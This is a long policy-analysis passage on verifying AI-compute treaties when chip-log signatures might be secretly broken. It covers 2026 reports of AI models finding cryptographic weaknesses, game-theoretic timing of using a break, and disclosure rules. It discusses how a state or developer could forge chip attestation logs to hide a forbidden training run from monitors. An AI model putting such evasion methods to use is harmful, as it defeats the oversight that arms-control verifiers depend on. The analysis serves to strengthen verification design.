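The regulator would have more ways to discover this than a foreign state would. It can require companies to keep records, and the law can impose civil and criminal penalties for breaking the rules. It could also get evidence from the electricity supplier, the chip manufacturer and the company that runs the data centre. Cankaya assumes that in the worst international case, a government and all its companies would work together to deceive the verifier. A domestic developer would have to deceive its suppliers or persuade them to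 join in. Several developers might still each contribute a small part of their chips to one forbidden run. Shavit proposes monitoring them all as if they were a single owner, which requires many more inspections.

A regulator may not learn of a break even if another part of its government knows about it. Swiss intelligence similarly kept what it knew about Crypto AG from the police. An intelligence service using a secret break against foreign chips might be equally reluctant to warn a regulator that domestic developers could exploit the same weakness.

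In the domestic case, a developer of advanced AI could discover a secret break even if it employs no codebreakers, because it can use its newest systems before anyone else. If one of those systems found a weakness in the signature scheme that protects the chip logs, the developer could know about it before the regulator, the chip manufacturer or the intelligence services did.

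## Weaknesses found by AI systems in 2026, and what was kept private

In July 2026 the American AI company Anthropic published two attacks that its language model Claude Mythos Preview had found against cryptographic designs. Neither attack endangered any system in use. In December, Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI confirmed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported these weaknesses to the US government but did not publish them. Outsiders could examine the July results in full, but they know about the later ones only from cautious statements, leaks and guesses.

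### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme that was a candidate to become a NIST standard. In 2022, NIST asked for more signature schemes that could withstand quantum computers, and HAWK had reached the third round after two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos found a much faster attack on HAWK in about 60 hours.

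HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The private key is a simple description of the grid, and the public key describes the same grid in a way that hides the simple description. Mythos looked for a symmetry, a way to move the grid that leaves it looking the same, as a quarter turn does to a square grid. Earlier researchers had proved that someone who could efficiently find an unusual symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme, but they had not established whether anyone could find one efficiently. Mythos found one and used it to shorten the search for the private key.

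For HAWK-256, a small version the designers had published as a challenge, the expected number of operations needed for an attack fell from 2^64 to 2^38. A computer doing a million of these operations per second (a speed chosen for illustration) would need about 585,000 years for 2^64 operations and just over three days for 2^38. Breaking the versions meant for real use is still infeasible, but the designers would have to double HAWK's key size to restore the intended security, which would cancel much of the efficiency that made the scheme attractive.

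The researcher who ran the project knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattice cryptography. Several copies of Mythos read published papers, ran computations and exchanged messages. One copy dismissed the decisive idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. The researcher mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas. Using the model cost about $100,000.

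Mythos used familiar mathematical tools in the attack but applied them more thoroughly than the human reviewers had. Other schemes that few people have studied may be vulnerable to the same approach.

The attack was also easy to check, because anyone can run the program and see whether the key it recovers makes valid signatures. A forger could likewise test a forged signature with the verifier's public procedure, so it would not need an expert to confirm that an AI-generated attack worked.

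### Seven rounds of AES

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is a cipher that NIST adopted in 2001, and software almost everywhere now uses it. The version with a 128-bit key, AES-128, scrambles each block of a message in ten rounds. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos improved an attack on the seven-round version.

The attacker first builds a huge table of possible intermediate results, then works from the encrypted text and looks for a match in the table. In one stage of the earlier attack, the attacker had to try 256 values of an unknown quantity and look up each one. Mythos devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256 values, so the attacker no longer has to try each one.

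In a simpler case, suppose an attacker wants to find the list 5, 9, 2 in a table, but somebody has added the same unknown number to every entry of the stored list. Searching for the list itself would mean trying every possible number. The differences between neighbouring entries, +4 and −7, are the same whatever the number was, so the attacker can store and look up those instead.

Mythos's fingerprint takes longer to compute, which offsets part of the gain. With other improvements, the whole attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best of its kind, depending on how one measures the running time. It still needs about 2^89 operations, and the attacker must first get the holder of the key to encrypt 2^105 blocks that the attacker chooses. That is about 6.5 × 10^32 bytes, more than 10^17 times the amount of text that Coppersmith considered infeasible for an attack on DES. The result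 does not threaten AES with its full ten rounds.

Mythos did this work almost alone, but a researcher had to push it to try. It first reported that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher. The researcher replied that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and need prompting. Over the next three days, the researcher sent only three more substantive messages, telling Mythos to keep to the same target and look for something worth publishing. Mythos produced about a billion tokens in all, which again cost roughly $100,000.

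Mythos took about a week to devise the attack. Two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Nobody can run an attack of this size, so the claimed speed comes from theoretical analysis and deserves less confidence than the HAWK result.

Anthropic also reported preliminary attacks on shortened versions of two other ciphers:

| Target | Part attacked | Best earlier attack | Attack by Mythos |
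|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | The whole scheme, in a small version | 2^64 operations | 2^38 operations |
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 rounds | Impractical | 200 to 800 times faster, still impractical |
| LEA, a cipher for small devices | 13 of 24 rounds | 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 work | Fewer than 2^30 messages, under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 rounds | More than 2^70 pairs of messages and 2^90 decryptions | Practical, details not yet published |

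Mythos improved attacks on SHA-1, the revised version of the Secure Hash Algorithm, by less than a factor of ten. None of the July results broke RSA, elliptic-curve signatures or any other scheme a verifier would be likely to use. They still show fast progress, because according to Anthropic, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers a year earlier.

To track this progress, Anthropic worked with academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin on CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers on which anyone can test a language model. A government could use it to follow the abilities of released models, but not those of a model that a company or rival state keeps private.

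### The lattice papers of 30 November

On 30 November Anthropic released four papers with results from another unreleased Claude model. They concern the lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two NIST standards meant to withstand quantum computers. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* explains that ML-KEM helps two parties establish a shared key and that ML-DSA creates and checks signatures. Anthropic had shown the results to outside cryptographers on 16 November, and a panel of 21 of them, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, published its assessment the same day as the papers.

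The main result is a method for a large quantum computer, a machine that nobody has yet built. Its advantage is asymptotic, meaning that it appears only when the lattices become large enough. Two invented formulas illustrate this. Suppose that for a lattice of size *n*, an old method takes 2^(*n*/2) steps and a new one takes *n*^(10 log₂ *n*) steps:

| Size *n* | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
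| 256 | 2^128 | 2^640 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^1000 |
| 4,096 | 2^2048 | 2^1440 |
| 65,536 | 2^32,768 | 2^2560 |

The new method wins easily at the large sizes at the bottom of the table and loses badly at the small sizes at the top. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are at the top because both use components of size 256. Their stronger versions use more components of that size, not larger ones, so they are no closer to the range where the new method wins.

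According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of the standards, a scale the group called "galactic". The best earlier attacks need much less computation but are still far beyond practical reach.

Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and other results in the papers strengthened the theory behind lattices without the special structure that the standards use. But lattices with that structure now look somewhat less safe in the long run. The review group expects researchers to improve the attack soon and does not know whether the improvements will make the actual standards easier to break. According to the Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, a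 member of the group, said the theoretical result was still very far from a practical one.

Anthropic and OpenAI have said that the government warning two days later was unrelated to these papers, although many people had assumed a connection.

### Six days of statements

On the day Anthropic released its papers, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had recently told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes the report. Chen warned that a breakthrough in encryption could "melt the internet". The subjects he listed included factoring, which RSA depends on, and discrete logarithms, which elliptic-curve signatures depend on. A few hours before Anthropic's release, two members of the US Congress asked for a classified briefing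 on whether AI could break encryption.

On 2 December the NSA, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in a joint statement that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptography currently in use". After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that recent advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". The NSA used stronger language when it separately told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to newer algorithms. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, it described the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, as a "significant threat".

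NIST posted a short statement late on 3 December, which Soghoian (2026) summarises in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. NIST said it remained confident in its standards against quantum attack and would soon bring forward the dates for retiring older ones. The statement named no algorithm and apparently did not address the private disclosures.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which the NSA had briefed, was the first body from another government to confirm the discovery. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to the NCSC, the discovery concerned algorithms currently in use, other than those in the lattice papers. This is the best outside confirmation so far, although Whitehouse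 did not say whether his own experts had checked the mathematics or had relied on the NSA.

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and did not affect NIST's newer standards. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries, so outsiders cannot check how promptly they reported them.

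The next day, VandeHei (2026) reported in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, "to a lesser extent", Google had been discussing the problem privately with the Trump administration since the summer. The administration had asked them to pause this work, but he could not establish whether all of them did.

The New York Times had also reported that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptographic research, according to an AFP story in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies argued against slowing legitimate research in their joint statement, and AFP inferred that both were continuing. That may be right, but the companies did not mention any request. They wrote only that they test what their models can do before releasing them, which a company could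 do while pausing its search for better attacks. Chen's instruction suggests that OpenAI did stop at least some of the work.

### How serious the findings are

The companies admitted to "weaknesses", while VandeHei writes that they have not "cracked" encryption. Both can be true. The AES result was also a weakness, because it made an attack several hundred times easier, but the attack remained impossible in practice. VandeHei adds that the companies think they could plausibly crack encryption with enough computing power. He doesn't say how much, so it could be a week in one data centre or more chips than exist.

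An example with invented numbers shows how much that figure matters. Suppose a state attacks one signing key with 20,000 chips, each performing a billion steps of the attack per second.

| Steps needed for one key | Time on 20,000 chips |
|---|---|
| 2^128 | About 5 × 10^17 years |
| 2^80 | About 1,900 years |
| 2^70 | About 1.9 years |
| 2^60 | 16 hours |

The first row is roughly the work that the best published methods need for a 256-bit elliptic curve. A discovery that reduced the work to the second row would be major news among cryptographers, but it would still not let a state forge a single log. In the third row, a state could obtain one key after almost two years of work, which might be worthwhile for a certificate authority's key but not for a single chip's. In the last row, it could forge almost anything it wanted.

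The official phrase "immediate and widespread" leaves open the third row, because an attack that a rich state could already carry out against a few valuable keys would be immediate but not widespread. The companies' wording, that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public", also leaves it open, because the public has little to fear from somebody who spends two years on one treaty key. This doesn't show that such an attack exists, but it does mean that the reassurances address the concerns of banks and website owners better than those of a treaty verifier.

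The two official texts differ partly because they were written for different readers. The NSA addressed the owners of classified and military networks, who must expect the best-funded attackers and keep secrets safe for decades. The joint statement was for everyone. Those who issued it also had a reason to prevent panic, while the NSA had a reason to frighten slow-moving contractors.

In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), outside experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, called the matter a strategic priority but said people were reading too much into the warnings. Both comments came before the companies' own admission and are consistent with it.

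The companies then brought forward their own switch to newer algorithms from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. This suggests more urgency than their words did. A company is unlikely to accept so much expense and disruption over a purely theoretical result, but it might if it expected its next model to find something worse.

### Which algorithms

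Nobody known to have seen the findings has publicly said which algorithms they affect. Most speculation concerns 256-bit elliptic curves, particularly P-256, which NIST approves for signatures. Anyone who solved the mathematical problem behind such a curve could work out a signer's private key from the public one.

The case that P-256 may be weak started with the NSA's guidance, which told operators to find and remove several unapproved algorithms. According to Xataka's *Casi todo Internet ya cifra para la era cuántica*, the list included 256-bit curves and EdDSA, a signature method that uses such a curve, but not RSA. Valsorda, who maintains the cryptographic code of the programming language Go, concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He thought RSA and a larger curve, P-384, might be safe for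 the time being.

The list can also be explained without a new attack. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the NSA did not describe the listed algorithms as broken or weakened, and that it had not approved any of them for national security systems. The agency dropped P-256 from its own requirements in 2015, and nobody has confirmed an attack from that time either. This explanation fits P-256 better than EdDSA, which appears to be a new addition.

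Other evidence supports Valsorda's inference. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, but he cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, according to thezvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Google was among the companies in contact with the NSA, so it may have known more than the public did. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said that the government had briefed his company, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Prince may just have been cautious, but his remark is a reason not to assume that RSA is unaffected.

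Public research offers a possible explanation. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, which other researchers are still checking. Late that month a team from Bochum in Germany used the disproof in a preprint on elliptic curves, as Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* reports. For a curve with *b*-bit numbers, an ordinary computer would find the private key in about this many steps, where *c* is an unknown constant:

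2^(*c* × *b*/(log *b*)^(1/4))

For P-256, *b* is 256, so the method would take about 2^(152*c*) steps, where 152 is 256 divided by the fourth root of log₂ 256. If *c* were 1, that would be 2^152 steps, more than the 2^128 needed by the known attack. If *c* were one half, it would be 2^76, which would make P-256 insecure. The preprint doesn't give a specific number of steps for P-256, no reviewer has approved it, and nobody has publicly recovered a key with it. The companies may have found a version with a small *c*, or something entirely different.

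The evidence makes 256-bit elliptic curves the most likely candidate. But this evidence is weaker than the number of articles suggests, because many of them rely on the same guidance and on Valsorda's reading of it.

Whether an ordinary computer can break P-256 matters more for signatures than for secrecy. Xataka cites a test of 40 well-known websites in which 37 already offered encryption meant to resist quantum computers, but none used signatures meant to resist them, and 16 signed with P-256. Planners had given signatures lower priority because they expected that no one could forge them until a quantum computer existed. That reason no longer holds if an ordinary computer is enough.

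### Who knew, and what they could have done

By the summer of 2026, at least two companies and one government knew of weaknesses in widely used cryptography that almost no one else knew about. The NSA later told its British counterpart. Most academic cryptographers still had no access to the findings in December, and Soghoian understands that those who know have had to promise secrecy. These accounts contain no allegation that anyone has used the findings to forge a signature, read a message or deceive another state. The companies told the authorities and began replacing the weak algorithms, as a party acting in good faith would.

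The episode was nevertheless new in the history of secret breaks. IBM, GCHQ and the makers of Flame all had people whose job was to design or break cryptography. Here the discoveries came from commercial companies' tests of general-purpose AI models, and the secret lasted for months even though competing companies shared it.

It is unclear whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses. Soghoian argues that its hundreds of codebreakers must have produced something in eight decades, and that only people with access to classified information can say whether that included these weaknesses. VandeHei reports that the companies' progress "spooked" the agency, which could mean that it had just learned of the weaknesses, or that it had known for years and now feared others would find them. Whitehouse's remark that the discovery was new favours the first explanation, at least for Britain.

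The lead over the rest of the world may be short. Two companies made their discoveries separately within a few months of each other, so a third group with a comparable model could probably do the same. The companies wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". American intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work, according to VandeHei. Chinese researchers are also following the public results. After the Bochum preprint appeared, a team at Zhejiang University claimed to have a version of the algorithm that needs no random choices, although it depends on a construction that OpenAI has not yet described.

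Whether the weaknesses affect the signatures in AI chips' attestations depends on which algorithm is weak and which one each chip uses. The companies and agencies have not named the weak algorithm. If a chip does use it, replacing the algorithm could be slow. According to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), the NSA warned that hardware roots of trust "may be difficult to update throughout a device’s operational lifetime" and that a poor choice at purchase could mean replacing the hardware.

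## Use, save or disclose: the choices of the holder and the doubts of its rivals

The companies that found cryptographic weaknesses in 2026 told the US government and began replacing the weak algorithms. A state that made such a discovery could instead use it at once or save it for a more important occasion. Its rivals would not know which it had done, or whether it had found anything.

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the political scientist Robert Axelrod groups cracked codes with spies, double agents and new weapons, because using any of them to surprise an opponent usually risks revealing it. He illustrates the choice of when to act with a die game. On average, a player who acts on every roll wins $7, one who waits for a three or more wins $8.25, and one who waits for a six loses $3, because waiting costs money.

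### When to use a break

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted this theory to flaws in a rival's computer systems. In each period, for example a year, the holder of such a resource knows how much is at stake now but not what will be at stake later. It knows only how likely the various stakes are. The model has four main quantities:

- Stealth, *S*, is the chance that the resource will still work next period if the holder uses it now.
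- Persistence, *P*, is the chance that it will still work next period if the holder leaves it alone.
- The discount rate, *w*, is what one unit of gain next period is worth today. Axelrod and Iliev set it at 0.9.
- The value, *V*, is everything the holder can expect to gain from the resource over time.

If the holder uses the resource when the stakes are *s*, it gains *s* now and can expect *wSV* from later uses. If it waits, it can expect *wPV*. Using the resource is better when *s* + *wSV* exceeds *wPV*, so the holder should act once the stakes reach this threshold:

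*T* = *wV*(*P* − *S*)

Axelrod and Iliev do not print this formula, but it follows from their equation for *V*. They find the best threshold by calculating the value of each possible one. In one example, a die decides the stakes, *P* is 0.9 and *S* is 0.45. The value peaks at 6.52 when the holder acts on a three or more. The formula gives a threshold of 0.9 × 6.52 × 0.45 = 2.64, which also means acting on a three or more. When they raise *P* to 1 and *S* to 0.5, the value peaks at 7.69 when the holder waits for a four or more. The formula gives a threshold of 3.46, which also means waiting for a four.

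Suppose instead that the stakes can be any number from 0 to 1, all equally likely. The holder then acts in a share 1 − *T* of the periods and gains (1 + *T*)/2 on average each time. Axelrod and Iliev's equation becomes:

*V* = ½(1 − *T*²) / [1 − *wP* + (1 − *T*)*w*(*P* − *S*)]

Combining this with the threshold formula gives a quadratic equation for *T*:

*T*² − 2(1 + *k*)*T* + 1 = 0, where *k* = (1 − *wP*)/[*w*(*P* − *S*)]

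Three invented cases, all with *w* = 0.9, show how much the threshold can vary:

| Resource | *P* | *S* | Threshold *T* | Value *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to last, and fairly safe to use | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 1.04 |
| Very likely to last, but use would probably expose it | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Others will probably find it within a year | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The holder should act in about 63 percent of periods in the first row and about 40 percent in the second. In the last row, waiting is almost pointless. Waiting is more worthwhile when the stakes are occasionally enormous. If the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead of 1 to 6, the holder with *P* = 0.9 and *S* = 0.45 should wait for a roll of five or higher instead of three or higher, which doubles the average wait from one and a half periods to three.

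Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to four cases, including Stuxnet and China's halt to rare-earth exports. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, used four unknown software flaws. Any of them could have been patched, so the worm had low persistence. It had good stealth and escaped detection for 17 months, partly because it kept the control panel from showing changes in the centrifuges' speed. The stakes were high, and the attackers apparently used it as soon as they could, as the model predicts. China's export halt in September 2010 did not fit the model. China controlled 97 percent of world rare-earth exports, and Japan released a detained Chinese fishing captain within three days of the halt. Importing countries then invested in other sources, so China could not use the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have waited for higher stakes.

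The cases illustrate the model more than they test it. Axelrod and Iliev judged stealth, persistence and stakes after the event, without measuring them. When a government's decision did not fit the model, they concluded that the decision was probably a mistake.

### How well the model fits a forger

The model treats each use as a single event, but a state hiding a forbidden training run would have to forge records for months. Suppose the run lasts 90 days, the chips report daily, and each day's forgeries have a 99 percent chance of escaping notice. If the days are independent, the chance that the break stays secret for the whole run is 0.99^90, or about 40 percent. The forger can't reduce the risk by stopping, because the rival keeps the old records. Ultra's users, by contrast, could leave a decrypt unused.

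A forged log is harder to explain away than a sunk submarine. If an inspector proves that a chip was training a forbidden model on a day when its signed log shows it idle, the rival has good reason to stop relying on the signature scheme, even if it cannot tell whether somebody broke the scheme or stole the key.

The forger could also lose the agreement itself if exposed. Axelrod and Iliev say that a holder should count such political losses, but their worked examples leave them out. If every use in the first row of the table carried an expected loss of 0.2, the threshold would rise from 0.37 to about 0.47. If the expected loss were greater than 1, the highest possible stake, the holder would never use the break.

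This loss helps to reconcile two claims that seem to conflict. Axelrod suggested in 1979 that negotiators could sometimes divide a treaty into stages with fairly even stakes, so that neither side would ever have a reason to break it by surprise. In the 2014 model, a holder facing constant stakes should use its resource as soon and as long as possible, because no better occasion will come. The earlier advice works if a violator would gain less from each violation than the treaty is worth to it. Such stages may be hard to arrange for AI, where one large training run could matter more than years of small violations. Axelrod also assumes that the stakes do not depend on the holder's decision, but a cheating state decides when to start its forbidden run.

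Even a holder that expects a long peace may have reason to use its resource rather than save it. Axelrod points out in a note, crediting William R. Harris, that such a holder could use it to influence the other side's defence investments. Forged logs could do this by persuading a rival that it could safely slow its own AI development.

Persistence is difficult to estimate. Axelrod and Iliev cite research finding that other people independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 percent of flaws in the Firefox and Chrome browsers over three years. That corresponds to a yearly persistence of nearly 0.99, as in the second row. But two AI companies separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography in 2026, which suggests that the persistence of some mathematical breaks may now be closer to that in the last row. Axelrod and Iliev expected the growing market for software flaws to lower persistence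 too, because more people would be searching for them. Holders would then act sooner and at lower stakes.

Even after someone else rediscovers a break, it remains useful until the finder reveals it and the verifier changes its scheme, which may take years if the scheme is built into chips. As a published replacement date approaches, the chance that the break will still be useful next period falls towards zero, and so does the holder's reason to save it. Announcing a move to safer signatures could therefore encourage a holder to forge records while it still can.

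### What clean reports can show

In the earlier example of diverted chips, state B began with a 20 percent estimate that state A was cheating and could never get it below about 1.2 percent. The initial estimate means that, of 1,000 states in A's position, 200 would cheat and 800 would comply. Honest states always pass B's checks, and 5 percent of the cheats, or 10 states, hold a perfect break. B's checks would eventually catch the other 190 cheats, but B could not distinguish the remaining 10 from the 800 honest states, so the floor is 10/810. If half the cheats held a break, 100 would remain and the floor would be 100/900, or about 11 percent.

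Bayes' rule gives the probability after any number of reports. Let *p* be the initial probability of cheating, *f* the chance that a cheater holds a break, and *q* the chance that a cheater without one passes a single check. After *n* clean reports, the probability of cheating is:

*p*[*f* + (1 − *f*)*q*^*n*] / (*p*[*f* + (1 − *f*)*q*^*n*] + 1 − *p*)

As *n* grows, *q*^*n* shrinks to nothing and leaves the floor, *pf*/(*pf* + 1 − *p*). The following figures assume that each check has a 10 percent chance of catching a cheater without a break:

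| Clean reports | No cheater has a break | 5 percent of cheaters have one | 50 percent have one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 8.0% | 8.7% | 14.4% |
| 30 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 11.5% |
| 100 | Under 0.001% | 1.2% | 11.1% |

B could easily set *f* too low. It is the chance that A has a break if A is cheating, which may be higher than the chance that A has one at all, because a break makes cheating more attractive. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 states hold a break and 30 of those cheat, while 200 states still cheat in total. Then *f* is 30/200, or 15 percent, although only 5 percent of all the states hold a break, and the floor is 30/830, or 3.6 percent.

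The calculation also assumes that A either cheats throughout or complies throughout. But a holder following Axelrod and Iliev's advice would send true reports until the stakes were high enough. They warn defenders not to judge their own vulnerability by what happens when little is at stake. B could therefore learn less from clean reports in quiet years about a year in which one training run could decide the competition. Axelrod thought leaders tend to become overconfident about predicting their opponents at such times. He also rejected the sociologist Erving Goffman's suggestion that people should trust nothing once the stakes are high enough, replying that they have to trust something.

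A must also doubt B's reports, and has more reason to, because it knows the scheme can be broken while B only suspects it. If A thinks B's mathematicians could find what its own did, it might put the chance that a cheating B holds the same break at 50 percent. A's floor would then be 11 percent, while B's would still be 1.2 percent. A could avoid this conclusion by assuming that "nobody but us" could find the break, but the 2026 discoveries make that assumption risky. A could ask for more inspections or a new signature scheme, but B might guess why. Otherwise, A would have to rely on records that it knew someone could forge.

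Such doubts can feed on each other. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether two rational players could become more likely to attack because each fears what the other fears. A treaty could have a similar effect if states cheat partly to protect themselves against cheating. Suppose that each state's chance of cheating is 10 percent for its own reasons, plus half of whatever chance it thinks the other has. If each first assumes 10 percent for the other, its own chance becomes 15 percent. Once each allows for that, it becomes 17.5 percent, and the figures settle at 20 percent. If a rumour raised each state's chance of cheating for its own reasons from 10 percent to 15, the final figure would be 30. Axelrod and Iliev's model gives only one side a resource, and they leave the two-sided game to later research.

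### What governments require discoverers to disclose

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter it published in November 2017, to decide whether to reveal flaws it knows about. *Document* (Sauter, 2017) reproduces the White House announcement, which begins with the danger to a country that has moved much of what it values onto digital systems. Under the charter, several agencies weigh that danger against the intelligence they could gather by keeping a flaw secret. An official said at the time that the United States had "given up some really exquisite capabilities" through disclosure, according to FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), but outsiders cannot compare these with the capabilities it kept.

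The process does seem to cover some mathematical breaks. An earlier version of the rules, which EFF (2015), an American digital-rights group, obtained and published, requires anyone in government who finds a flaw in "any cryptographic function, whether in hardware or software, certified or approved by NSA" to report it to the NSA. The 2017 charter has the same clause. The NSA both protects American systems and breaks foreign ones. A break of P-256 might fall outside the clause, because the NSA dropped that curve from its own requirements in 2015, but the government could still handle it as an ordinary flaw.

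Other parts of the process are less suited to mathematics. Under the earlier rules, flaws found in open, unclassified research with federal funding need not go through the review, although the process's secretariat must be told about them. Disclosure usually means warning the company that can repair the product, but no company owns an elliptic curve or can repair one with an update. Private discoverers may also publish their work without asking the agencies. OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention the process in their joint statement.

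China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products, in force since September 2021, leave companies less choice. A company must report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. Nobody may give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. The rules concern products, so it is unclear whether a mathematician who broke a signature scheme would have to report the break. Officials could argue that every device using the scheme has a flaw.

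Both countries' rules set out when people at home should inform their government, but do not require that government to warn a treaty partner. A Chinese researcher who broke the scheme protecting the chip logs might commit an offence by telling American inspectors.

### Secrecy and disclosure

Publishing a break would let anyone forge records until every verifier had changed its scheme. A discoverer can reduce the danger by warning people without revealing the method, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. But their warning did not name the weak algorithm, so a treaty verifier could not have known which signatures to distrust. Naming it would have helped verifiers but also shown other researchers where to look.

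An intelligence agency might keep a break secret so that it can read a rival's messages. It could argue that this makes the agreement safer, since the messages might reveal a forbidden training run. This is reasonable as long as the rival does not have the same break. But the agency could not easily present what it had learned to a third state without revealing how it knew, so it would need a second source, as Ultra's users did.

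Governments can also try to limit who makes such discoveries. The NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to restrict this research to tightly defined teams working closely with the agency, according to Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. The companies replied, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Restricting the work to small teams might still keep a rival from stealing it, preserving at least part of the lead. The companies also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

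They also argued that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. This is true only if people hear about successful attempts. If discoverers keep their successes secret, a scheme that seems to have survived 20 years of attacks may have been broken long ago.

A mutual agreement gives the holder another reason to disclose. In ordinary espionage, a state can quietly move its own networks to a secure cipher and leave its rival with the broken one. Under an agreement, A relies on the broken scheme to check B's reports and cannot change the scheme on B's chips without B's consent. A state with excellent satellites and informants might accept the risk of relying on a broken scheme because it has other ways of watching its rival, but the risk is much larger for a state that depends mainly on the records.

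Disclosure might build trust, since A would be giving up an advantage. But B would want to know how long A had known and which records it had signed in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic have declined to give exact dates for their discoveries, but B could hardly accept the same refusal from A. Each month A stays silent, it signs more records that B would later doubt, so disclosure may do A more harm the longer it waits.

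Prompt disclosure therefore seems the better choice for an honest party, which can tell the other parties that the scheme is broken but withhold the method until they have replaced it. Secrecy makes more sense for a state that is willing to cheat or that values what it can read more than the agreement.

### A rumour without a break

Suppose B will stay in the agreement as long as it can eventually bring its estimate of the probability that A is cheating below 5 percent. If that estimate starts at 20 percent, B can do this only if it thinks a cheating A would have less than about a 21 percent chance of holding a perfect break. B would therefore stay if it put the chance of a break at 5 percent. A convincing rumour that somebody has broken the signature scheme could raise that figure to 50 percent, and B would then leave, even if A's conduct had not changed and no break existed.

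The speculation about elliptic curves in December 2026 could have changed such estimates within days. A treaty verifier using P-256 would have had to decide what to believe before anyone confirmed which algorithm was weak.

Someone who has a break can prove it without revealing the method. B could create a key pair, keep the private key secret, and ask the claimant to sign a new message of B's choosing. A valid signature would show that the claimant had either broken the scheme or stolen the key. A refusal would prove little, because a real holder who wanted to keep the break secret would also refuse. A has no similar way to prove its innocence, just as the NSA had none with Dual_EC_DRBG.

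Dishonest states could exploit this. A government that wanted to leave the agreement could spread a rumour, then cite it as the reason. One that had secretly broken a newer scheme could cast doubt on a sound older one so that its rival would switch to the newer one. German commanders made a similar mistake without any prompting when they moved important messages from Enigma to another machine whose traffic the Allies were also reading.

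Most past users, however, reacted too little to warnings. Crypto AG's customers kept buying machines after Reagan described Libya's messages in public, and NIST left Dual_EC_DRBG in its standard for years after researchers explained the backdoor. So a rumour alone would probably not end an agreement that both governments wanted to keep. The danger is greater if one of them already wants to leave, or if the agreement gives B no way to check A except the records in doubt.

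## Designing a regime that survives a secret break

A verifier can never be certain that its rival hasn't broken the cryptography, so a sound regime should keep working even if the rival has. Its designers can require a forger to break several cryptographic schemes at once, and for some tasks they can use methods that no amount of computing will break. They can also collect evidence that doesn't depend on cryptography. These safeguards cost money or reduce secrecy, and each leaves some kinds of cheating possible.

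### Several signatures on one record

A hybrid signature consists of two or more signatures from different schemes on the same record, all of which must be valid. As Bindel, Hale and colleagues explain in *Hybrid Signature Spectrums*, the record is meant to remain authentic as long as at least one of the schemes is unbroken.

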